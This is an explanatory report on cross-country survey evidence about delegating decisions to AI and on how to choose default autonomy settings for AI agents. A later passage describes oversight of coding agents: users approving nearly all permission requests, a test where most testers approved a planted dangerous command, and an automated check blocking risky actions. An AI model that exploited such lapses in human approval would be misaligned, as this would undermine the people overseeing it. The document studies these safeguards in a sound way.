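These figures are a model's predictions for a typical person in a typical country. Such predictions tend to lie further from 50% than population averages, so all four figures for the companion are above the average of 75.7%, and some of the gaps look larger. The researchers' second model, which averages over all respondents, implies that women were about 10 points less willing than men to accept an AI doctor, 9 points less willing to accept an AI teacher and 6 points less willing to accept either of the other two.

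The survey measured trust in information people see online, not trust in AI. Someone who believes most of what they read may just be a trusting person. The paper also describes the scale as running from complete distrust to complete trust, yet states that higher scores mean less trust. This contradiction is probably a slip, since the reported effect is in the expected direction.

The gender gap hardly varied with people's trust, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety or loneliness. For the AI doctor, the gap was 14.4 points among people with low trust and 14.6 among those with high trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that women may see more risk in AI or use it less, but their analysis included neither risk perception nor AI use.

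Other research doesn't consistently find women more reluctant. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, which used scenarios instead of direct questions, reports that men were less likely than women to trust algorithms, and that earlier results on gender were inconsistent. When people could delegate a decision to another person, Australian women gave up more than men to keep it, but women in France and Japan did not. To find out whether women's reluctance is specific to AI, researchers would have to ask the same people about an unfamiliar human doctor as well.

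### How much of the variation lies between countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues used a multilevel model to separate differences between countries, between people in the same country, and among one person's answers about the four roles. The model expresses agreement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. A 50% chance of agreeing has log-odds of 0, and a 75% chance has log-odds of about 1.1.

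The published results allow an estimate of the between-group share for countries:

1. The adjusted intraclass correlation is 0.52. This is the share of the variation that lies between countries and between people combined, after the model has accounted for their measured characteristics. The other 0.48 lies among each person's own answers.
2. In a model of this kind, the variance within a person has a fixed value of π²/3, or about 3.29. If 3.29 is 0.48 of the total, the total is about 6.85, and countries and people together account for about 3.56.
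3. The variance between countries is 0.54, and 0.54 / 6.85 is about 8%.

This assumes that the 0.52 covers both countries and people and comes from the same model as the 0.54. The 3.29 is set by the method's convention rather than measured. Leaving out the differences among each person's answers would raise the country share to about 15%. The model also gives each country a single level of willingness for all four roles, so a country where people are keen on AI teachers but wary of AI doctors would look average.

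A rougher calculation from the raw percentages gives similar results. The share of people willing to accept an AI doctor had a standard deviation of 12.0 points across countries, a variance of 0.0144. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), or 0.248 when 45.3% say yes. Differences between countries therefore account for about 6% of the total variance. The same calculation gives 8% for the AI teacher, 9% for the companion and 11% for the mental-health adviser.

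Yankouskaya and colleagues emphasize a different figure. After they adjusted for people's characteristics, the most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 points. This is compatible with a share of 8%, because it compares the two extremes out of 35 countries. (The gap would also depend on the role. The published variance fits a 30-point gap best for a role that most people accept, such as the companion, and implies a wider one for the doctor.)

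People's answers overlap a great deal even between countries with very different levels of acceptance. If 57% of people in one country and 33% in another would accept an AI doctor (one standard deviation above and below the average), two people picked at random, one from each country, would give the same answer about 48% of the time. About 14% of the time, only the person from the less willing country would say yes.

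The 8% may also include differences that have nothing to do with AI. All four statements are worded in favour of AI, so a national habit of agreeing with statements would look like willingness. Online samples tend to include too many urban and educated people, which may distort the results more in countries where fewer people are online.

In Jungherr and colleagues' 2026 survey on military AI, differences between the nine countries accounted for a similarly small share of the variation in support, about 5%. Adjusting for people's views and characteristics, such as how useful they thought AI was and how readily they accepted military force, removed nearly half of the variation between countries. In the 35-country study, adjusting for individual characteristics removed about 28% of it.

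### Decisions by governments, communities and armies

Later surveys have asked more directly who should decide, or who will. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in member countries, most of them rich democracies. On average, 37% of people were confident that government agencies using AI would keep human oversight and let humans make the final decision in critical areas, while 36% were not. These answers show what people expect rather than what they want, since someone who would like AI to judge benefit claims and someone who dreads the idea might both doubt that humans will keep the final say.

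Respondents also judged five other outcomes, including lower costs, better services and fair treatment. About 35% were confident of none of the six outcomes, and 22% of five or six. The share confident of none rose from 24% among people under 30 to 41% among people aged 50 and over. It was 38% among women and 31% among men. Women were only modestly less familiar with AI than men, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain much of the gender gap.

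The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked people how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them, and 8.4% chose a human who would. The most popular answer, chosen by 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they make the decision. People could choose only one answer, so some who would tolerate an AI decision may have picked something they liked better. Still, few chose a human to decide for them either, which suggests that people mainly wanted a say.

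The same survey asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. These answers don't measure the intrinsic value of a decision right, because a criminal sentence is a judge's decision and respondents gave up nothing by objecting. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, and two-thirds were under 35, so the percentages don't represent any country's population.

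Human control also mattered to people's views of military AI. In all nine countries, Jungherr and colleagues found the least support for a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, average support fell below 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question was about a defensive system, and people might have been less willing to accept one that attacks.

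People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support this system (a standardized effect of −0.17). The objection had almost no relation to support for military AI overall (−0.02), which included uses such as planning evacuation routes. People's unease seems to depend on what the AI decides, which a general question about support for military AI would not have shown.

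### Explanations for the gaps between countries

In the 35-country survey, willingness was high in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China and low in France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that decisions by rule-following machines may seem more legitimate in the first group because those countries have tighter cultures, meaning that people follow strong norms and punish those who break them. They did not test this or any other explanation for the country differences, because their model included no country characteristics.

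Another possible cultural explanation, the interdependent model of the self, fits Japan badly. If people who see themselves as connected to others were generally readier to let AI decide, Japanese people should be among the more willing. Yet *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* reports lower trust in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. This result gives little support to a simple divide between East and West, though trust isn't the same as willingness to delegate.

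Trust in institutions explains differences in attitudes to AI between people better than it explains differences between countries. *Beyond the machine* surveyed more than 3,000 people in Japan and the United Kingdom and found that trust in government, university scientists and other people most consistently predicted trust in AI. The OECD found that people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but that countries with more trust were not necessarily more optimistic.

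An invented example shows how both can be true. In country A, 70% of people trust the government. Of those, 50% welcome government AI, compared with 30% of the others, which makes 44% overall. In country B, only 40% trust the government, but 65% of those people and 45% of the others welcome government AI, which makes 53% overall. People who trust the government are more favourable in both countries, but country B is more favourable overall despite its lower trust, so something other than trust in government must explain that difference.

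Political regime could partly explain why countries differ. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared democracy scores with average attitudes to AI in 47 countries, using a survey of 48,340 adults from late 2024 and early 2025. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more. A country five points higher on the ten-point democracy index scored about 0.67 points lower on acceptance. Adjusting for national income, age, gender, education and knowledge of AI reduced the difference to about 0.23 points.

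The result held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. It mostly held when they accounted for how individualistic each country is, though they had that measure for fewer countries. One reason they suggest is that people used to opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less. Respondents in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes.

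The evidence for a link with democracy is still modest. The fullest model has 11 predictors for 47 countries, which makes the predictors' effects hard to separate. In that model, democracy's link with trust in AI is no longer statistically reliable, although its links with acceptance and with seeing AI as trustworthy are reliable.

Experience with AI also helps explain why acceptance differs between countries. The democracy index alone accounted for 49% of the differences, and adding AI knowledge, confidence in using AI and training in it raised this to 88%. The OECD survey shows a similar link among individuals. About three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others were confident of five or six good outcomes from government AI, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with AI.

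But experience may not be the cause. People who like AI are more likely to learn about it, and people who rate most things generously will rate both AI and their own knowledge highly. Researchers could test whether experience matters by giving free access and training to randomly chosen people in several countries. If the gaps between countries shrank, lack of experience would be part of the explanation.

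People may also welcome AI where the human alternative is poor. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that shortages of doctors and teachers make people readier to accept a machine. Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project give some indirect support. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives ranked near the bottom. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* also reports more trust in chatbots than in elected representatives across several surveys in 2025. Given these levels of trust, it would make sense for people to be more willing to replace politicians with AI than doctors, and doctor was the role that the fewest people in the 35-country survey would give to AI.

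This evidence doesn't establish that the quality of human services explains the gaps between countries. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* reports broadly similar, low support for delegating medical decisions to algorithms in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Those results fit the explanation if patients in the three countries are about equally satisfied with their doctors, but they fit most other explanations too.

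A better test would offer people in many countries a choice between an AI diagnosis today and a human one after a day, a month or six months. If the gaps between countries mostly disappeared when the wait was the same, access to doctors would explain much of them. If the gaps remained, researchers would have more reason to look at culture, politics or experience. Without such tests, these explanations are hard to separate because countries with fewer doctors often also differ in income, schooling and politics.

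### Using AI without giving up the decision

Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google and found that in all but one, more than half of respondents had used AI in the past year. In a survey of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy EY (2026), most had used AI in the past six months, but only 16% had used systems that act for them without human intervention. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (EY, 2026) describes a "meaningful minority" as already letting AI decide. Even these people may have approved the general task in advance, and some may not have realized that they could change the settings.

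People can ignore an AI's advice, so a traveller might ask an AI about hotels in Lisbon every day and never let it book one. AI can also help people make decisions they would otherwise leave to others. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot to explain a scan may be better able to disagree with her doctor. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey on community decisions, 77.2% of respondents said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personalized report on how the decision would affect their household.

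Studies of patients show the same difference between wanting AI involved and wanting it to decide. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 71.4% of 13,806 patients in 43 countries preferred hospitals and other facilities that use AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviews nine studies of who patients wanted to provide their care. Most preferred a physician supported by AI to an AI acting alone, though some were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

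People who think AI makes better decisions don't necessarily want it to decide. In the survey on community decisions, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives could, about ten times the share who most wanted an AI to decide for their community. Some may have meant only that their representatives decide badly. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten people preferred AI systems that ask permission in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking makes them slower.

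To measure how willing people are to give up a decision, researchers would have to name one that respondents now make themselves and explain that the AI's choice would be final. They would also need to offer an equally good human delegate, to distinguish people who want to decide for themselves from people who object to AI. EY came closer than most with a survey that covered specific tasks. In it, 36% said they would trust AI to apply discounts automatically, though few people would much mind giving up that decision.

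## Whether one default for AI authority can suit everyone

No single default can suit everyone, because people want very different amounts of AI authority, and a separate default for each country would probably fit them only slightly better. Settings adapted to the person and the task would work better, but people are poor at describing what they want, and an AI system can easily misread their behavior. Some actions may also need a human's approval even when the user would rather skip it, because a mistake would hurt someone else.

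### The average and what it leaves over

Suppose each user has a preferred level of AI authority, *a*, from 0 (the agent asks before doing anything) to 10 (it decides everything). The agent starts at a default, *d*. The mismatch is (*a* − *d*)², so being 4 points off is sixteen times as bad as being 1 point off. For any default:

average mismatch = variance of *a* + (average of *a* − *d*)²

The variance measures how much users differ, and no single default can reduce it. The second part is zero when *d* equals the average preference, so the average is the best single default.

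If a company sets each country's default at that country's average, the defaults account for differences between countries but not for differences among people in the same country. Compared with one default for everyone, this reduces the mismatch between defaults and people's preferences by the share of variation that lies between countries. That share was about 5% in the comparison of Chinese and American ratings of control, and roughly 8% in the 35-country survey of willingness to accept AI. If preferred authority varied in the same way, about 95% or 92% of the mismatch would remain.

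These figures are only illustrative, because neither study measured how much authority people would give an agent. People's answers also contain random error, which looks like variation within a country. If error made up 30% of the variation, the true shares would be about 7% and 11%.

An unusual country can also benefit a lot from its own default, even when the share is small. If the worldwide mismatch under a single default is set at 100, the 8% figure implies a mismatch of 124 in a country whose average lies two standard deviations from the typical country's. Giving that country its own default would lower its mismatch to 92, a drop of about a quarter, though few countries are that unusual.

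The model also assumes that too much authority is no worse than too little. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2025), in *A Human-in-Control Model*, argue that both kinds of mismatch burden workers, who have to adapt when their workplace pushes them to delegate to AI and when it stops them from delegating. But one mismatch may do more harm than the other. An agent that asks too often wastes a traveller's time, while one that asks too seldom may buy her a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. If excess authority does more harm, the best default is below the average.

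### Five users who can change the setting

Users can usually change a default, but doing so takes time and attention. Suppose that effort is equivalent to 10 points of mismatch, and users change the default whenever their mismatch is larger than that. The table shows five invented users from two countries.

| User | Country | Preferred authority | Mismatch if the default is 4 | Mismatch if the default is 2.5 |
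|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | 1 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Tom | B | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Lea | B | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Omar | A | 4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Eva | A | 10 | 36 | 56.25 |
| Total if nobody can change the setting | | | 50 | 61.25 |
| Total if changing it costs 10 | | | 24 | 15 |

If nobody can change the default, the best choice is the average preference, which is 4. If people can change it, only Eva benefits from doing so, because she loses 10 points by switching instead of 36 by staying. Since Eva will change the setting anyway, the company can choose a default for the other four, whose average preference is 2.5. Setting the default there reduces the total loss from 24 points to 15. The best default is therefore the average preference of the people who will keep it.

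Basing each country's default on its survey average would make things worse here. The average is 5 in country A and 2.5 in country B. If country A's default were 5, both Maya and Eva would change the setting, and the total would rise to 21.5. Without Eva, country A's average is also 2.5, so the two countries need the same default. Separate defaults could work better with other numbers, but a few enthusiasts can make a country look readier for automation than most of its people are.

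This depends on how easy the setting is to change. If changing it meant losing more than 45 points, perhaps because few people could find the menu, the best default would again be 4, and Eva would have to accept it.

### What users did with a cautious default

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how people treat a single default. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

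Anthropic acknowledges that the default may explain part of this rise. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to set it up. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. Most sessions by experienced users still included some approvals, so experience had not led everyone to the same setting.

In the model, people who change the setting choose exactly the level they want. Many real users seem to have allowed more than they wanted. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human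 oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar responses to frequent requests among OpenAI's users. These people may have wanted fewer questions rather than none, and found it quickest to allow everything. A default that is too cautious can therefore leave some users with less protection than a moderate one would.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most of its individual and team plans. An automated check now allows actions that seem safe and blocks those that seem risky. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. The change will suit people who were tired of approving commands, but new users who want to approve each command now have to find the setting.

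### Defaults for countries and groups

A company doesn't need to know much about a person to choose a better default than it could from their country alone. If the answer to a question has a correlation of *r* with preferred authority, a default based on that answer removes *r*² of the mismatch. A correlation of .28 is enough to remove 8%, the same as a default based on country. But a general questionnaire may not predict preferences even that well. When Hass let students delegate judgements about skin photographs to an automated system, their trust in automation correlated at most .16 with how often they delegated. A default based on a correlation that low would remove less than 3% of the mismatch.

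Defaults for other groups may be even less useful. In the 35-country survey, women were about 10 percentage points less willing than men to accept an AI doctor. If half the users are women, that gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. A company that gave women a more cautious medical agent would stereotype millions of users for almost no benefit.

Any default is a guess about people the agent doesn't know yet, and a worldwide default based mainly on American users could impose American habits on everyone else. This is a good reason to survey users in many countries before choosing the default, but a weaker reason to sort users by nationality, particularly when differences in translation or answering habits may have produced the gap between two countries. A country's average is more useful as a first guess that the agent drops as soon as it learns something about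 the user.

### Defaults for tasks

Willingness to accept AI varies about as much between roles as between countries. In the 35-country survey, the standard deviation across the four roles was about 12 points, the same as across countries for the AI doctor. So setting a default for each role would also, by itself, leave most of the mismatch between defaults and people's preferences.

Among software developers, how much autonomy people give AI agents seems to depend more on the person than on the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate the autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Yet 12% supervised their agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning. Differences between developers accounted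 for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%.

If the developers' ratings match what they want, the model gives these results:

| Policy | Mismatch left |
|---|---|
| One default for everyone | 100% |
| One default for each activity | 97.9% |
| One setting for each developer | 72.4% |
| Each developer's setting, adjusted for the activity | 70.3% |

The last row is still high because every developer's setting is adjusted by the same amount for a given activity. Part of what remains is probably random error, and part may come from developers who trust an agent with different things. One might let it write tests but not documentation, while another does the reverse. Only a separate setting for each person and activity would suit both. The developers' share may also be too high, because some people give high ratings to everything.

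In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, a 2019 survey of 100 tasks, Lubars and Tan found that respondents on average did not favour full automation for any task, although some chose it. A task's average may therefore be of little use to a designer. Defaults based on those averages would never start with an agent that decides everything, so the people who wanted one would always have to change the setting.

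People may have good reasons to want different levels of authority for different tasks. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how people trade control for better results. In the first of three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income and rated whether they would prefer help from a human expert or an algorithm, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option came with a promised return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically.

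A high return moved the average preference 2.4 points toward the algorithm when the algorithm offered it, and 2.1 points toward the expert when the expert did. Leaving participants the final say moved it by only 0.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. In the second experiment, 210 people were given £1 of real money to invest. Returns mattered almost as much as before, but having the final say no longer made a reliable difference.

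The third experiment, which was about dating, had quite different results. Each delegate was either 75% or 95% accurate at picking a match. Having the final say shifted people's preferences by 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 to 1.3 points for higher accuracy. The 210 participants also slightly preferred the human matchmaker, whereas neither investment experiment found a reliable preference for humans or algorithms.

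People plausibly care more about choosing a date than an investment, but the experiments can't fully establish this. The high return was seven times the low one, while the better matchmaker was only 20 percentage points more accurate. If the investments had returned 9% and 11%, people might have cared more about control there too. Each experiment also had different participants, so the results don't show how much a person's wish for control changes between tasks.

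A company can also set defaults according to what could go wrong. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend letting an agent read files and make reversible changes to its own copy automatically, but requiring a person's approval before it sends an email or enters a grade. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user lets the agent read a calendar freely but has it ask before sending an invitation. Developers seem to think similarly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that whether they gave permission depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running.

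A single default for AI authority fails when the same action has different consequences for different people. Sending an invitation is trivial for someone arranging lunch with a friend, but perhaps not for someone inviting an estranged brother to a wedding.

### Asking each user

Instead of guessing which default people want, a company can make them choose before they start, which economists call active choice. The best-known evidence comes from Carroll, Choi and colleagues, who studied an American company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees stayed out unless they signed up. In their theory, active choice is the better option when people want very different things and tend to put off changing a default, which may well be true of people who use AI agents.

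Asking burdens everyone, including people whom the default would have suited. If that burden is 2 points for each of the five invented users and they all answer perfectly, the total is 10, which is better than the 15 under the best default. If each answer is off by 1 point, the total rises to 15, the same as under the best default.

People may well be off by more than that. Wu and colleagues first tried to measure autonomy with the five roles from operator to observer, but participants in pilot sessions found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale. A first-time user booking a holiday is unlikely to find the question easy if people testing a survey about coding agents struggled with it.

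It may also be a mistake to ask people for a single number. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recommends separate settings for the AI's share of the work, collaboration, leadership and authority. These would describe people's wishes better, but four settings for each of ten tasks would mean 40 questions, and most people would probably click through them without much thought.

An agent could spread the questions out by asking about each kind of action the first time it comes up. A traveller who has just seen the agent find a good hotel has a better idea of what she would be handing over than when she signed up. Who raises the subject may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and others in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started delegation themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. An agent might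 therefore do better to show the traveller where she can give it more authority than to keep asking for it.

### Learning from what users do

A system can also infer what people want from their behaviour. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees personalized defaults as a way to get much of the benefit of active choice without making everyone choose. However, they require a company to collect information about people and may give people less practice in deciding.

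Even poor evidence about a person can quickly become more useful than knowing their country. Suppose each observation of a user's behaviour contains random error with four times the variance of people's actual preferences. After *n* observations, the share of the mismatch left is 4/(4 + *n*), which is 80% after one, 50% after four and 20% after sixteen. But this only works if the errors are independent. If a user approves everything out of habit, each click repeats the same error, so a thousand clicks are no more informative than a few.

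In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared learning from a person's choices with following their instructions. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she hadn't thought to rule out. The agent might have avoided this by looking at her past bookings.

The experiment used lotteries instead of flights:

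1. 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose lotteries for them.
3. They made 13 new choices themselves.
4. One AI agent saw only a participant's first 13 choices and another saw only the instructions. Both tried to predict the new choices.

An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted correctly 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that saw the instructions and 74% for the one that saw the choices. If the researchers picked informative lotteries, two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the agent that saw the instructions.

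Participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions from a participant's choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time. The AI's instructions were also more than six times as long as those participants wrote.

Participants' choices produced better predictions than their instructions for 46% of them, instructions produced better predictions for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should choose for them, 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked that agent, which is not reliably different from guessing. Letting users decide whether an agent should learn from their words or their behaviour may therefore not help much.

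The experiment tested how well an AI could predict people's choices, but didn't measure how much authority they wanted to give it. A traveller's bookings may show that she likes small hotels without showing whether she would let an agent book one. An agent could learn about that from how often she approves, rejects or interrupts its actions, but approvals are easy to misread. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, so a system that treated each approval as a wish for automation would infer that nearly everyone wanted nearly everything automated.

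Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that people have more to say about what the agent should do than about each step, so an agent might reasonably stop asking about routine commands but keep showing its plans.

A user's instructions can also conflict with their behaviour, as when they tell an agent always to ask but then approve everything within a second. In the lottery experiment, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts, while one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. For questions of authority, it seems safer to follow the instructions, because fast approvals may be a habit, but the user must have thought at least briefly when writing the instructions.

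### When the default creates the preference

A company can't conclude that users like its default just because most of them keep it. In the five-user model, people leave the setting alone if their mismatch is no more than 10 points, which means they want a setting within about 3.2 points of the default. With a default of 4, those who keep it could want anything from 0.8 to 7.2. Someone who wants to approve nearly everything and someone who wants to approve very little could both keep the default, and the company couldn't tell them apart by that behaviour.

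People's preferences may also shift toward the default. A man who has let an agent book his trips for two years may no longer want to choose hotels, partly because he is out of practice. If he says he is happy with the setting, he is sincere, but his answer doesn't show that he would have chosen it at the start.

Some influence is unavoidable, since every product needs a starting setting. But a company could measure that influence by randomly giving new users one of two defaults and, after six months, asking them all to choose a setting with none preselected. If both groups chose similar levels of automation, the earlier differences in their settings came from inertia. If people who started with more automation still chose more of it, the default had changed what they wanted, and the company could no longer justify it by citing users' preferences.

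### Users who delegate more than they can judge

The model is based on the assumption that people should get the level of AI authority they prefer, but some may prefer to give AI more authority than they can supervise. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

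Asking people for approval also doesn't guarantee that they will think about the request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote. Even so, people protecting their own files would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did to match the check.

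People can also delegate too little. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser suggested offers, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own offers, and in a third players could let an AI delegate act for them. The adviser was the favourite of 44% of players and the delegate of 19%, but groups earned significantly more only when the delegate was available. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions.

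These players weren't necessarily making a mistake, since some may have valued making the choice themselves enough to give up some winnings for it. But people can only make that trade knowingly if they have some idea of how much they are giving up. An agent could tell a user how often her changes to its suggestions have improved the result, or how many risky commands she has approved, and let her choose the setting.

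### A minimum for the sake of other people

Letting users decide how much authority an AI has is harder to defend when someone else bears the risk. A manager may be happy to let an agent email clients without review, but the clients never agreed to the risk of having their details sent to the wrong address. The mismatch model includes only the user's preferences, so the manager's preference alone would determine the setting.

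One solution is a fixed minimum of human approval for certain actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. Unless the user switches to a separate "autopilot" level, the agent asks before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off approval requests for routine commands. The slides from UT Austin suggest a stricter minimum, approval by two people, for irreversible actions such as deleting data.

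Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the test with dangerous commands supports its argument. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would avoid most of the friction. When Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in a thousand actions. Users might also pay more attention if they got fewer requests, but most of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so an automated check would still be needed alongside the human one.

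Many people might accept such a minimum. In the survey of developers, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The remaining 35% would lose some convenience, but other people depend on that code too.

Delegating to an AI can also benefit people other than the user. In the bargaining games, players without AI help earned about 22% more when others used the delegate, because it proposed trades that benefited both sides. A minimum level of human control therefore makes most sense for specific actions that could seriously harm others, such as publishing private data or deleting shared files. For choices that mainly affect the user, such as which hotel to book in Lisbon, there is little reason to override the user's preference for more or less automation.
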